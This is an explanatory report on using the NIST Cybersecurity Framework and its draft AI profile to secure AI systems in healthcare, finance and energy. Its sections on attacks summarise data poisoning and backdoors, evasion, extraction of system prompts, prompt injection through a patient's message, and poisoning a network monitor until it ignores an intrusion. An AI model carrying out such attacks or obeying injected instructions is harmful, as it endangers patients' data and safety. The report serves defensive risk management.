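# Using the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to Secure AI Systems in Healthcare, Finance and Energy

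## The Cybersecurity Framework and the AI systems it would cover

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of attacks on an organisation's computers, networks and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, published the first version in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, banking and healthcare whose failure would endanger the country. Many of those operators now run AI systems. A hospital may use one model to flag suspicious scans and another to draft letters to patients, a bank may use one to screen payments, and a power company may use one to forecast demand. These systems share the weaknesses of ordinary software and have others that come from the way they learn from data and respond to text. It is an open question how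 far a framework that predates most of these systems can govern their security.

### From an executive order to version 2.0

The CSF began as a substitute for legislation. The 112th Congress (2011–2012) put considerable effort into bills on critical infrastructure security but passed none (Congressional Research Service, 2014). On 12 February 2013, President Barack Obama instead signed *Executive Order 13636* (2013), citing "repeated cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure". A president can direct federal agencies by order but cannot place new duties on private companies without authority from Congress. The order therefore relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and their regulators' existing powers.

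Obama gave NIST the job of drafting the framework. According to the White House's *Cybersecurity* page on the order, the agency had to work with the private sector, identify existing voluntary standards and industry practices, and build them into the framework. FEMA's *Executive Order 13636* explains that the framework also had to be technology-neutral, meaning it could not favour one kind of machine or product. This requirement allows NIST to apply the CSF to AI, but it is also why the CSF contains so little that is specific to AI.

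Version 2.0 followed on 26 February 2024. *NIST CSF 2.0*, by the security software company SaltyCloud, calls it the first major revision. NIST added a sixth Function, Govern, and extended the framework from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind. Many of these were already using it, including, according to NIST, federal agencies. NIST (2024) writes in version 2.0 that the outcomes apply to "all types of technology environments, including cloud, mobile, and artificial intelligence systems". AI is therefore formally in scope, although none of the 106 outcomes mentions it.

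### Functions, Profiles and Tiers

The centre of the framework is a list of outcomes, which NIST calls the Core. Its six Functions are divided into 22 Categories and then into 106 Subcategories, each of which describes one outcome an organisation might want to achieve.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | One of the outcomes, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 31 | The organisation knows its suppliers and ranks them by criticality (GV.SC-04) |
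| Identify | 3 | 21 | The organisation keeps inventories of its software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) |
| Protect | 5 | 22 | The organisation makes, protects and tests backups of its data (PR.DS-11) |
| Detect | 2 | 11 | The organisation monitors outside service providers for signs of trouble (DE.CM-06) |
| Respond | 4 | 13 | The organisation contains incidents (RS.MI-01) |
| Recover | 2 | 8 | The organisation checks the integrity of backups before restoring from them (RC.RP-03) |

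Each code consists of the Function, the Category and a number. The numbers skip in places (PR.DS-02 is followed by PR.DS-10) because NIST moved some outcomes when it revised version 1.1 and left their old numbers unused. NIST cautions that the order and size of the groups do not indicate importance, and that the Core is not a checklist of actions.

An organisation applies the Core by writing Profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now and to what extent, and a Target Profile records which ones it has decided to aim for. Organisations with shared interests can also publish a Community Profile, which sets a baseline for a sector, a technology or a type of threat. Each member can use it as the starting point for its own Target Profile.

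NIST suggests five steps for using a Profile to change practice, which a single Subcategory can illustrate. Under PR.AA-05, access permissions must "incorporate the principles of least privilege and separation of duties". Least privilege means that each person or program has only the access its task requires, and separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. For example, a hospital might buy a language-model assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up their records and drafts replies for a nurse to send.

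1. The hospital sets the scope. This Profile will cover the assistant and the systems it connects to, and nothing else. An organisation can have as many Profiles as it likes.
2. It gathers information: the access policy, the contract with the vendor, the list of accounts the assistant uses.
3. It writes the two Profiles. At present the assistant logs in through one account that can read and change every patient's record, because that was the quickest way to install it, and nobody has looked at the account since. In the target state the assistant can read only the record of the patient it is answering, cannot change any record, and has its permissions reviewed by a named manager every quarter.
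4. It compares the two and draws up a plan. The power to change records goes first, since a false entry about an allergy could injure someone. Narrower reading rights take longer because the vendor has to alter the product.
5. It carries out the plan, updates the Current Profile, and repeats the exercise when something changes.

The hospital had to determine for itself that the right limit was one record at a time. Another hospital might choose one ward at a time and record the same outcome as achieved. This flexibility lets a rural clinic and a national bank use the same document. It also means that a reader learns very little from an organization's claim to follow the CSF without seeing its Profile.

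Tiers are a separate scale for how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), it handles risks case by case and is generally unaware of those that come from its suppliers. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved some practices, but they may not cover the whole organisation. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the organisation has formal policies, which staff follow consistently and review. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), it adjusts its practices as threats change and uses real-time or near-real-time information to act on supplier risks. The hospital's forgotten account is typical of Tier 1. Because Tiers measure only management, a hospital at Tier 4 could still be running a model that a determined attacker can fool.

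### Risk-based and voluntary

"Risk-based" means an organisation chooses its outcomes, and how much to spend on each, according to what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. It may reduce a risk, transfer it (by buying insurance, say), avoid it by giving up the activity, or accept it. A bank that records a weakness, judges it minor and leaves it alone is using the framework properly, although the same decision would be a violation under a compliance regime with fixed requirements. The approach depends on accurate risk estimates, and a security team has far more experience to draw on when estimating the risk of a stolen laptop than that of a manipulated model.

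The CSF is voluntary in the sense that it places no legal duty on anyone, and NIST does not inspect companies or fine them. But others can require its use, and NIST acknowledges that organisations may adopt the framework "voluntarily and through governmental policies and mandates". A regulator with authority over the security of banks or power companies can require the CSF by rule. It can also name the CSF in guidance as one acceptable way to meet an existing duty, in which case a firm that chooses another way would have to explain why. Or its examiners can start asking to see a firm's Target Profile.

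The 2013 order allowed for this. *Summary of Final Cybersecurity Executive Order* (Mintz, 2013) describes a programme in which the Department of Homeland Security would support voluntary adoption and coordinate incentives for it. The order also encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to consult on possible responses to cyber risks, but did not require them to take part. Customers can also apply pressure through contracts, and NIST suggests that buyers use a Target Profile to tell suppliers what they expect. Any resulting duty falls under the framework's GV.OC-03, which covers understanding and managing an organisation's legal, regulatory and contractual requirements.

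### Outcomes, controls and trustworthiness

Two other NIST documents are easy to confuse with the CSF. The first, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls, which are specific safeguards for security and privacy. If the outcome is that the assistant's permissions follow least privilege, the controls are the restrictions, reviews and technical settings that achieve it. Controls and outcomes do not match one to one. NIST notes that a control may be only one of many references an organisation needs for a single Subcategory, and that a requirement in a broader policy may partly address many Subcategories.

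NIST publishes mappings, called Informative References, that connect outcomes to controls and to other standards and regulations. In August 2026 it issued the final version of a short guide to them, which it announced in *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026). These mappings matter more for AI than they may seem to, because organizations need workable controls to achieve the outcomes.

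The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in 2023, covers whether an AI system is trustworthy in general, including whether it is secure. A hospital using the AI RMF would also want to know whether the assistant's drafts are accurate, whether they serve some groups of patients worse than others, and whether anyone can explain them. The AI RMF has four Functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its terms are easy to confuse with those of the CSF, because both frameworks are divided into Functions, Categories and Subcategories, and both have a Function called Govern. For cybersecurity, the AI RMF mostly refers its users to other tools, including the CSF, as Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. That document is NIST's draft Community Profile for AI. NIST is also drafting control overlays,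 which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI systems.

Anyone looking for these documents needs to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" (SI). On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one but keeps the existing legal definition. NIST now calls its draft the *Cyber SI Profile* on its website. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that agencies' websites were using both terms.

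### What there is to protect

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, distinguish predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The scan reader is predictive and the letter-writing assistant is generative. Predictive systems still made up most industrial uses when the taxonomy appeared in March 2025. A deployed system of either kind has training data, a model and outputs, and a generative one usually has several more parts that an attacker can reach:

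- the training data, including any of the organisation's own records that went into fine-tuning (further training for a particular task);
- the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so that whoever copies them has, in effect, copied the model;
- the prompts, both what users type and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of it;
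- retrieved documents, such as web pages, emails or patient records, which the system fetches while it is running and adds to the model's input;
- tools and accounts through which the system acts, for instance a database login or the ability to send email;
- the outputs, which a person may read or which other software may carry out with no human check.

The hospital probably does not hold all of these. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, one organisation often collects the data and trains the model while others build the application and run it. The hospital controls the assistant's accounts and the records it can retrieve. The weights may be on a vendor's servers, and even the vendor may know little about the training data if it licensed the model from someone else. The hospital therefore relies heavily on the ten supply-chain outcomes under Govern, which were written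 with conventional suppliers in mind.

### Four kinds of attack

The terms for the attacks come from the same taxonomy. NIST is building on it in the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), whose project page lists the taxonomy as the only directly related publication.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or modifies samples in the data from which a model learns, so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker can do this without breaking into any system. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how someone could buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. One kind of data poisoning installs a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern and work normally otherwise.

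Evasion happens after training. The attacker changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces the wrong output. Researchers have used this method to make image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. The equivalent in a hospital would be an altered scan that the model misclassifies but a radiologist still reads correctly.

Extraction attacks steal information by querying a model. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to infer its architecture or parameters, often to prepare for another attack. In data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reveal text from its training data, documents in its current input, or the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small, fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

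Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its developer's instructions in the model's input. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the system later retrieves, and the user may be the victim. A patient's message to the hospital's assistant could contain an instruction to include another patient's details in the reply. The weakness is hard to repair because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

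Vassilev and colleagues leave out conventional attacks on the computers that run AI, which they assign to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, and failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. Both omissions are reasonable in a taxonomy of this kind, but a hospital has to deal with these problems as well as the attacks the taxonomy covers.

### Where the existing outcomes might stop

The CSF already seems to cover some of these problems. If a thief copies model weights from a hospital's server, PR.DS-01, the outcome on protecting stored data, applies to the weights just as it would to payroll files. The CSF also already covers stolen passwords, including one for the assistant's account.

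Other outcomes seem to need adaptation. ID.AM-07 calls for inventories of "designated data types", which include training data and prompts only if the organisation designates them. Under ID.RA-09, an organisation assesses the integrity of software before acquiring it. This makes sense for models too, but Vassilev and colleagues report that finding a backdoor in a model takes new methods beyond the usual vulnerability scans.

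Some problems may not fit any outcome in the Framework. If the assistant invents a dose without an attacker's involvement, the hospital has a serious safety problem, but no Subcategory covers whether an output is true. Staff may not know at first whether a wrong dose came from an error or an attack, which makes it difficult to leave such errors to the AI RMF alone.

The boundaries between these groups are less firm than they look, because many Subcategories are broad enough to cover almost anything. PR.DS-10 concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in use, which on a generous reading includes prompt injection. Yet Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on, and that many defences are used because they appear to work and may fail against the next technique. A hospital could therefore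 put PR.DS-10 in its Target Profile and have no dependable way of achieving it. It would be fairer to count a risk as covered only if a security team can start from the outcome, find the gap and know how to close it, as it could with the assistant's access permissions.

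## The framework's record in critical infrastructure

The case for extending the CSF to AI depends partly on whether it has made ordinary computer systems safer. The fullest public record on this question is a series of reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that many organisations use the framework, but it found much less evidence that using it has protected them.

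### Adoption by sector

Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors has at least one lead federal agency, such as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for healthcare or the Treasury for finance. In 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that none of the nine lead agencies had measured how widely their sectors used the CSF. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reported that, by late 2021, agencies had measured this for three sectors: defence contractors, government facilities and water. They had taken first steps in four others, including energy, but none in the remaining nine, including healthcare and finance.

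The government could question organisations in those three sectors about the framework because defence contractors were bound by contracts, federal offices had to follow orders, and the water utilities had requested technical help. Treasury officials, by contrast, told GAO that they had no authority to make financial firms answer such questions.

The figures that agencies do have are hard to interpret. The Department of Defense found that about 95% of the contracts it counted had a clause requiring security measures that it had mapped to the CSF. But its inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether contractors complied. The water sector has the closest thing to a before-and-after test. At their first assessment, 146 utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities, and after two follow-ups they reported 50%. That is worthwhile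 progress if the utilities reported accurately. However, there was no comparison group, utilities that ask for help may be more eager than most to improve, and nobody measured whether the utilities suffered fewer successful attacks.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) recommended that every lead agency collect and report improvements from using the CSF. By mid-2026, GAO had closed seven of the nine recommendations. The two still open concern energy and finance.

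| Sector | Best available figure on adoption | Recommendation to measure improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Hospitals answering a survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework (HHS, 2023) | Closed |
| Finance | No sector-wide figure | Open (February 2026) |
| Energy | 71% of respondents to a poll of experts at 77 companies reported using the CSF (reported 2022) | Partly addressed (June 2026) |

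Auditors can close a recommendation even if no one has found an improvement. They closed the one to the Department of Agriculture after it tried to measure improvement and concluded that the extent was unknown, partly because companies would not share the information. The healthcare figure measures how much of the framework the responding hospitals had adopted, not the share of hospitals using it or what changed as a result. In energy, 57 companies and other sector members answered questions about using the framework, and only 12 of them reported better basic security practices.

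The Department of Homeland Security came closest to measuring security itself. It found that the average number of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using) on the networks of organisations enrolled in its scanning service fell between April 2022 and June 2023. But the scans also show organisations which flaws to fix, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the CSF.

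### Insurance premiums

*From COBIT to ISO 42001* (McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies that found little empirical evidence that cybersecurity frameworks improve security. The most quoted figures in the CSF's favour concern the price of insurance, and insurers at least have a reason to judge risk accurately, because they lose money when they get it wrong.

These numbers come from KLAS Research's *Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2024* (2024), for which researchers interviewed 54 healthcare providers and insurers and four vendors between September and December 2023. Almost six in ten of the 58 organisations used the CSF as their main security framework. KLAS Research reports that the CSF users' premiums rose by one-third as much, in percentage terms, as other organisations' premiums, but the American Hospital Association (2024), a partner in the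 study, describes premium growth as one-third lower. If other organisations' premiums had risen by 15%, the CSF users' would have risen by 5% on the first account and by 10% on the second.

Either effect would be large, but the comparison covers roughly 34 organisations against 24, and they chose their own frameworks. A hospital with a well-funded security team is probably more likely both to adopt the CSF and to get a good price from an insurer. Insurers may also reward using a recognised framework because it looks reassuring on an application form. According to KLAS Research, the 2025 edition again found lower premium increases among CSF users. The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation, but self-selection could still account for it.

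Self-reports are also limited because the organisation decides what to disclose, and making disclosure mandatory does not fully solve this. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) analysed 3,440 statements that US public companies filed in 2024 under a new rule requiring them to disclose how they manage cyber risk, and found that their quality varied. Companies that had suffered incidents did not write better statements than others, and one of the researchers told the University of Vaasa that firms keep significant discretion over what they reveal. A more convincing study of the CSF would have outside assessors confirm which organisations had adopted it, then compare the change in their breaches or insurance claims after adoption with the change at similar organisations that had not adopted it.

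### The Change Healthcare attack

Change Healthcare processes payments and prescription claims for much of the US health system. In May 2024 Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that criminals had broken in that February by using stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone. The attackers moved through the company's systems and copied data. Nine days after entering, they released ransomware, which encrypts files so that the victim will pay to recover them. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

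The attack disrupted prescriptions and payments to medical facilities across the country, according to Nextgov's *HHS has still not addressed key cyber recommendations, GAO says* (2024). Danford's *GAO urges HHS to strengthen cybersecurity oversight* (2024) puts the losses at $874 million, and HIPAA Journal (2024) calls the attack the largest healthcare data breach on record. UnitedHealth later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people.

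Multi-factor authentication was a familiar safeguard. CSF 1.1, the current version when the attackers got in, gave it as an example under an outcome on authenticating users in proportion to the risk. UnitedHealth's own policy, according to Witty, required it on systems that outsiders could reach, but nobody had made sure that this server met the policy. The company had bought Change in 2022 and was still upgrading its older technology.

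This looks mainly like a failure to apply the framework's advice. A company that listed its systems and compared each one with its access policy should have found the portal. But the CSF's design also contributed. The phrase "in proportion to the risk" lets a company decide that a password is enough, and no outsider checks that decision or whether the company carried it out. Even if Change had a Target Profile that required multi-factor authentication everywhere, the portal could have remained without it.

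Many of the hospitals that depended on Change used the CSF, but they lost a vital service anyway when this shared supplier failed. In the 2025 benchmarking study, supply-chain risk management still had the lowest coverage of any Category in CSF 2.0. CHIME, an association of healthcare technology executives, calls this worrying in light of the attack. Respond and Recover had the strongest coverage. Hospitals had prepared better for incidents on their own networks than for the loss of a supplier, and they buy much of their AI from suppliers.

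### The argument over voluntary use

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that people had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021 and that many foreign governments had adopted it. Officials responsible for federal facilities told GAO that it gave them a common language for cyber risk. A common language also helps a hospital's security team explain a problem to its board or a supplier. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* concluded in 2015 that the framework met the legal requirements to be flexible and cost-effective. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report used the framework at least in part, and they described benefits such as identifying risks they had missed. However, these organisations volunteered, and there were too few of them to represent all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

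One weakness of the CSF is that it sets no minimum level of security. An organisation can follow its method, set itself an undemanding Target Profile and meet it. To provide a minimum, the Department of Homeland Security published performance goals in 2022, a shorter set of baseline measures aligned with the CSF and meant for organisations of every size, but these were also voluntary. Small organisations also struggle to use the framework at all. Officials told GAO that some lacked the money and others the skills, and the Environmental Protection Agency named lack of expertise as a continuing obstacle for water utilities.

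Organisations are also less likely to adopt the CSF where they have binding rules to meet. Treasury officials expected financial firms to concentrate on what their regulators require and doubted that they would implement the CSF unless regulators demanded it. After a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, led to petrol shortages, the federal government issued binding directives for parts of the transport sector. Rail operators, for example, had to report incidents within 24 hours and assess their vulnerabilities.

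Requiring organisations to use the CSF has also had mixed results. A 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it, but a year later reviewers judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework. HHS is supposed to lead the healthcare sector, but the accounting firm EY rated its security programme "Not Effective" for the 2025 financial year, the sixth year running, according to the department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

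EY organised that audit around the CSF's six Functions, so the framework can support verification when an auditor has the authority to inspect. The audit produced an independent public rating of HHS, though it did not make the department secure. Most hospitals, banks and power companies have no comparable rating, although regulators inspect some of them.

### Audits of AI coverage

Two audits have tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover AI. Both assessed documents that predate NIST's draft AI extensions, and both reached highly critical conclusions using methods that deserve scrutiny.

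McIntosh and colleagues compared CSF 2.0 with three other frameworks: COBIT 2019, for governing information technology; ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security; and ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. They divided security work into seven areas, such as incident response and staff training, and gave each framework a pass or a fail in each area for its coverage of the risks of large language models. The CSF, COBIT and ISO 27001 each passed in two areas, and ISO 42001 passed in four.

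The CSF's score should be one. The paper's table shows a single pass in the CSF column, for policy, and the accompanying text matches. The choice of risks matters more. The paper's list includes false statements, bias, slow responses, outdated training data and leaks of confidential data, but omits prompt injection and data poisoning. Much of the CSF's low score therefore reflects quality problems that a security framework is not meant to solve, and the evaluation reveals little about the attacks the CSF should help prevent.

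The researchers also scored the frameworks inconsistently. They failed the CSF on staff training because it does not mention language models, but passed ISO 27001 despite noting the same omission. ChatGPT-4 and Claude, then two human experts, reviewed their judgements, and the researchers reworked the analysis whenever a reviewer disagreed. Since this continued until everyone agreed, the final agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that users have to work out for themselves how the general outcomes of CSF 2.0 apply to language models.

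*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined NIST's AI RMF, a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI and a British toolkit on AI and data protection. Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded 136 "security concerns", 78 of them in the AI RMF. A concern was any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. Many involved vague wording. The researchers objected, for instance, that the AI RMF does not define "acceptable limits" or specify how often "regular tracking" should happen. They agreed closely about what to record, which suggests that they applied the definition consistently. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious.

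According to the paper's summary, the AI RMF "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". That figure is actually the share of recorded concerns that the researchers rated as high or extremely high risk. They did not count the risks that the AI RMF handles well, so the percentage cannot show how much it covers. The paper also reports the figure inconsistently, giving 56.41% elsewhere, while its breakdown by severity (49 serious concerns out of 78) works out to 63%.

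The researchers adapted their method from a 2020 study that found 148 issues in three conventional compliance standards, so the 136 they found in three AI documents is unremarkable by comparison. They acknowledge that they read each document in isolation, which particularly disadvantages the AI RMF because it refers its users to the CSF and other tools for security. They documented how much the AI RMF leaves to its users' judgement, a criticism that applies equally to the CSF.

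Two other papers reach similar conclusions qualitatively. Jakobs, Haufe and colleagues argue in *Adapting Cybersecurity Governance Frameworks to Manage Risks in Generative AI Systems* that generative AI brings risks beyond the scope of the CSF and ISO 27001, and they propose a few additional controls. Dhiman (2026) compares the AI RMF, ISO 42001 and the EU's AI Act in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* and sees a widening gap between all three and AI agents. He worked from documents and did not test his conclusions in organisations.

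*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists security standards for AI among the things the field still needs to establish. The standards it calls for would specify which components need securing, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate for each in its context. The CSF leaves organisations to decide how much protection is adequate, and neither audit tested how well they do this.

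## NIST's draft AI profile of the framework

Organisations that use CSF 2.0 have to work out how its general outcomes apply to AI, and the Cyber AI Profile is NIST's attempt to do part of that work. In the preliminary draft, which NIST released for comment on 16 December 2025, Megas and colleagues go through all 106 Subcategories, suggest how urgent each one is for AI, and describe what an organisation might have to do differently. The draft is a Community Profile, so it adds no outcomes to the framework and places no duty on anyone. It is unfinished. The glossary is blank, and NIST warns in a note before the tables that "significant changes are possible".

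To prepare the draft, NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a public workshop in April and ran three working sessions in August and September. According to NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, participants agreed to start from the CSF and wanted less redundancy across frameworks. They also discussed the need for separate Profiles for sectors such as healthcare, finance and energy. The December draft is a single Profile for all sectors, with the same priorities for two of its examples of AI use, restaurants that forecast demand and power grids that balance loads.

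### What the draft leaves to the reader

Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and they add only what AI changes. Where they found no considerations unique to AI, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the existing programme is sufficient. This is useful reassurance for a bank with a large security team, but a hospital that never finished its inventory of systems learns only that it still has to do so.

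The drafters leave "AI" undefined so that the document will stay usable as the technology changes. Their examples include language models, search engines, expert systems and A* search, a route-finding method from the 1960s. This range makes it hard to generalize about AI. In the row on dependencies, they write that "AI output is unpredictable", which is a fair warning about a language model but wrong about hand-written rules that always give the same answer to the same input. Security teams also have to decide for themselves which products to list as AI systems, and two teams in similar hospitals could produce very different lists.

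The draft is officially limited to cybersecurity, but it also includes advice on recognising an AI system's mistakes, on the quality of its data and on its bias towards certain inputs. This advice helps a little with the assistant that invents a dose without any attacker involved. Staff who follow it will at least expect such errors, although the CSF still has no outcome that covers them.

### Focus Areas and priorities

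The tables have a column for each of three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting the AI systems an organisation runs, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts. Thwart covers attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails. A further column, General Considerations, holds advice that applies to more than one Focus Area.

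Each Subcategory gets a separate priority in each Focus Area:

- 1 (high) marks the outcomes most critical to the Focus Area, which an organisation should typically address first.
- 2 (moderate) marks those to address next.
- 3 (foundational) marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent.

The numbers do not indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" that draws on expert judgement and observations in the field. They give no scoring method and invite organisations to change the numbers, as some certainly should. Understanding legal, regulatory and contractual requirements (GV.OC-03) gets a 1 under Defend, where the drafters see AI speeding up compliance work, but only a 3 under Secure. A bank whose examiners ask about its AI systems would probably give it a higher priority under Secure.

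The division into columns also separates related advice. One of the clearest accounts of an attack on an AI system is in the Defend column, under GV.SC-01, so someone who read only the Secure column would miss it. It describes data poisoning of a model that monitors a network and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker repeatedly sets off the model's alarm without harming the network, until the model learns to treat the behaviour as normal and stops reporting it. The attacker can then use that behaviour in a real intrusion. The draft recommends checking the data before the model learns from it, or stopping the model from learning while in use. The same kind of attack could happen to any system that learns from its own operation, including one that screens payments.

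### A hospital assistant in six rows

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example now lets its language-model assistant answer routine messages from patients without a nurse. The assistant still runs on a vendor's model and looks up patients' records. One row from each Function illustrates what the hospital would learn from the Secure column.

| Subcategory | Priority | Advice under Secure, in brief |
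|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05, understanding what the organisation depends on | 1 | Identify the business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams |
| ID.RA-01, identifying vulnerabilities | 1 | Identify, track and record new classes of vulnerability, "such as adversarial input" |
| PR.DS-10, protecting data in use | 1 | Expect difficulty in controlling what an AI system retrieves and shares |
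| DE.CM-09, monitoring software and its data | 1 | Track the actions AI takes, and possibly its inputs and outputs |
| RS.AN-07, preserving incident data | 1 | Keep records of dataset versions, training settings and training dates |
| RC.RP-03, checking backups before restoring | 2 | Consider whether the model's data caused the incident and needs changing |

The row on dependencies is the easiest to act on. The hospital would list the services that now rely on the assistant, such as answering messages at night, and tell the teams concerned. The General Considerations column adds guardrails and a backup plan, so the hospital would also decide who answers patients if the vendor's service fails. Many hospitals needed a plan like this when Change Healthcare went down. GV.OC-01, on understanding the organisation's mission, is rated 3, with a note that standard practices apply. That seems right,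 since buying the assistant doesn't change the hospital's mission.

The vulnerability row is harder. A flaw in conventional software usually affects particular versions, so a security team can record it, install the fix and close the entry. The assistant's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a message is not confined to one version, and the vendor may have no fix for it. Megas and colleagues tell the hospital to track such weaknesses but do not explain how to rate one or when to consider it closed. Under GV.RM-06, which gets a 2, they add that AI's unpredictability calls for different methods of calculating risk, but they do not supply any.

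For data in use, the draft profile compares two ways of looking up information. A conventional database query for one patient's record returns only that record. A semantic search returns whatever is closest in meaning to the request, so a question about a rash might bring up notes on another patient with a similar rash. The hospital can control the database query far more tightly than the semantic search. It follows that a model is as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access while running, a rule given in the General Considerations column. The recommended safeguards, listed under Defend, are removing sensitive data from prompts, filtering outputs and controlling access.

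Under DE.CM-09, the hospital could set an alert for when the assistant opens the record of anyone other than the patient who wrote to it. But the draft makes an exception for AI activities that a human initiates, where standard practices apply. Every conversation with this assistant begins with a patient's message, so the exception might cover everything it does.

The advice on incident data suits an organisation that trains its own models. The hospital does not have the training settings or dates, and would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep and share them. The hospital itself can preserve the patient's message, the records the assistant retrieved, the reply, and the version of the model in use. The draft profile mentions logs, inputs and outputs, but again under Defend.

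Restoring from a backup may not help if an attacker planted a malicious document in the assistant's reference material some time ago, because the backup will contain it too. Under PR.IR-03, Megas and colleagues point out that reverting to an earlier version of the model also won't help if that version has the same newly discovered weakness, and that building a resistant model may take considerable work.

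The biggest omission for this assistant is prompt injection. The term appears only once in the Secure column, in the row on threat intelligence (ID.RA-02), where the drafters note that new techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in the usual security sources. Elsewhere they use the broader term "adversarial input". A hospital could therefore follow every entry under Secure and still have no specific advice on the attack its assistant is most likely to face from the public.

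### How much of AI security is ordinary security

The figures below come from a hand count of the Secure entries in all 106 rows, and give a rough measure of how much NIST thinks AI changes. Each row counts once, under its stated priority. It counts as "standard" only if the drafters apply their set phrase to the whole entry.

| Function | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Standard practices apply |
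|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 10 | 15 | 18 of 31 |
| Identify | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 of 21 |
| Protect | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 of 22 |
| Detect | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Respond | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 of 13 |
| Recover | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 50 | 57 of 106 |

In the drafters' view, a normal security programme is enough for 54% of the outcomes, and 22% are high priority. Similarly, NIST (2026) wrote in slides for a working session in May that its separate draft controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to the controls for any other software.

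The figure of 57 overstates how much stays the same. In 15 of those rows, the General Considerations column contains advice. PR.AA-02, on verifying identities, has the standard phrase under Secure, but the general column recommends using cryptographic signing to tie an AI agent's identity to its credentials. In other rows, the advice missing from Secure appears under Defend. RC.RP-05, on checking systems after restoring them, also has the standard phrase under Secure, but the Defend column recommends checking restored models and training data for leftover poisoning. A model that reads medical scans needs this check as much as one that detects intruders.

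Many of the remaining 49 rows, however, describe familiar work. The advice under GV.PO-02, which gets a 1, is to update policies more often. DE.CM-06, on monitoring outside service providers, also gets a 1, although the drafters write that the methods do not change. (The count of 57 excludes this row because the drafters word the point differently, as they do in GV.SC-03.) Giving each user a separate account with limited access is an old principle, which the draft extends to AI systems.

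That leaves a fairly small set of problems for which the drafters offer no established method, including resisting adversarial inputs, investigating attacks that use them, predicting what a change to a model will do, and limiting what a semantic search reveals. These problems take up few rows but may account for much of the risk. The number of rows doesn't measure risk, because a Subcategory on physical access counts the same as one on data in use.

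The priorities mostly follow how much AI changes an outcome, although officially they express how critical the outcome is. Of the 50 rows with a priority of 3, 47 have the standard phrase. Of the 23 with a priority of 1, only two have it: GV.SC-07, on supplier risks, and PR.DS-01, on stored data.

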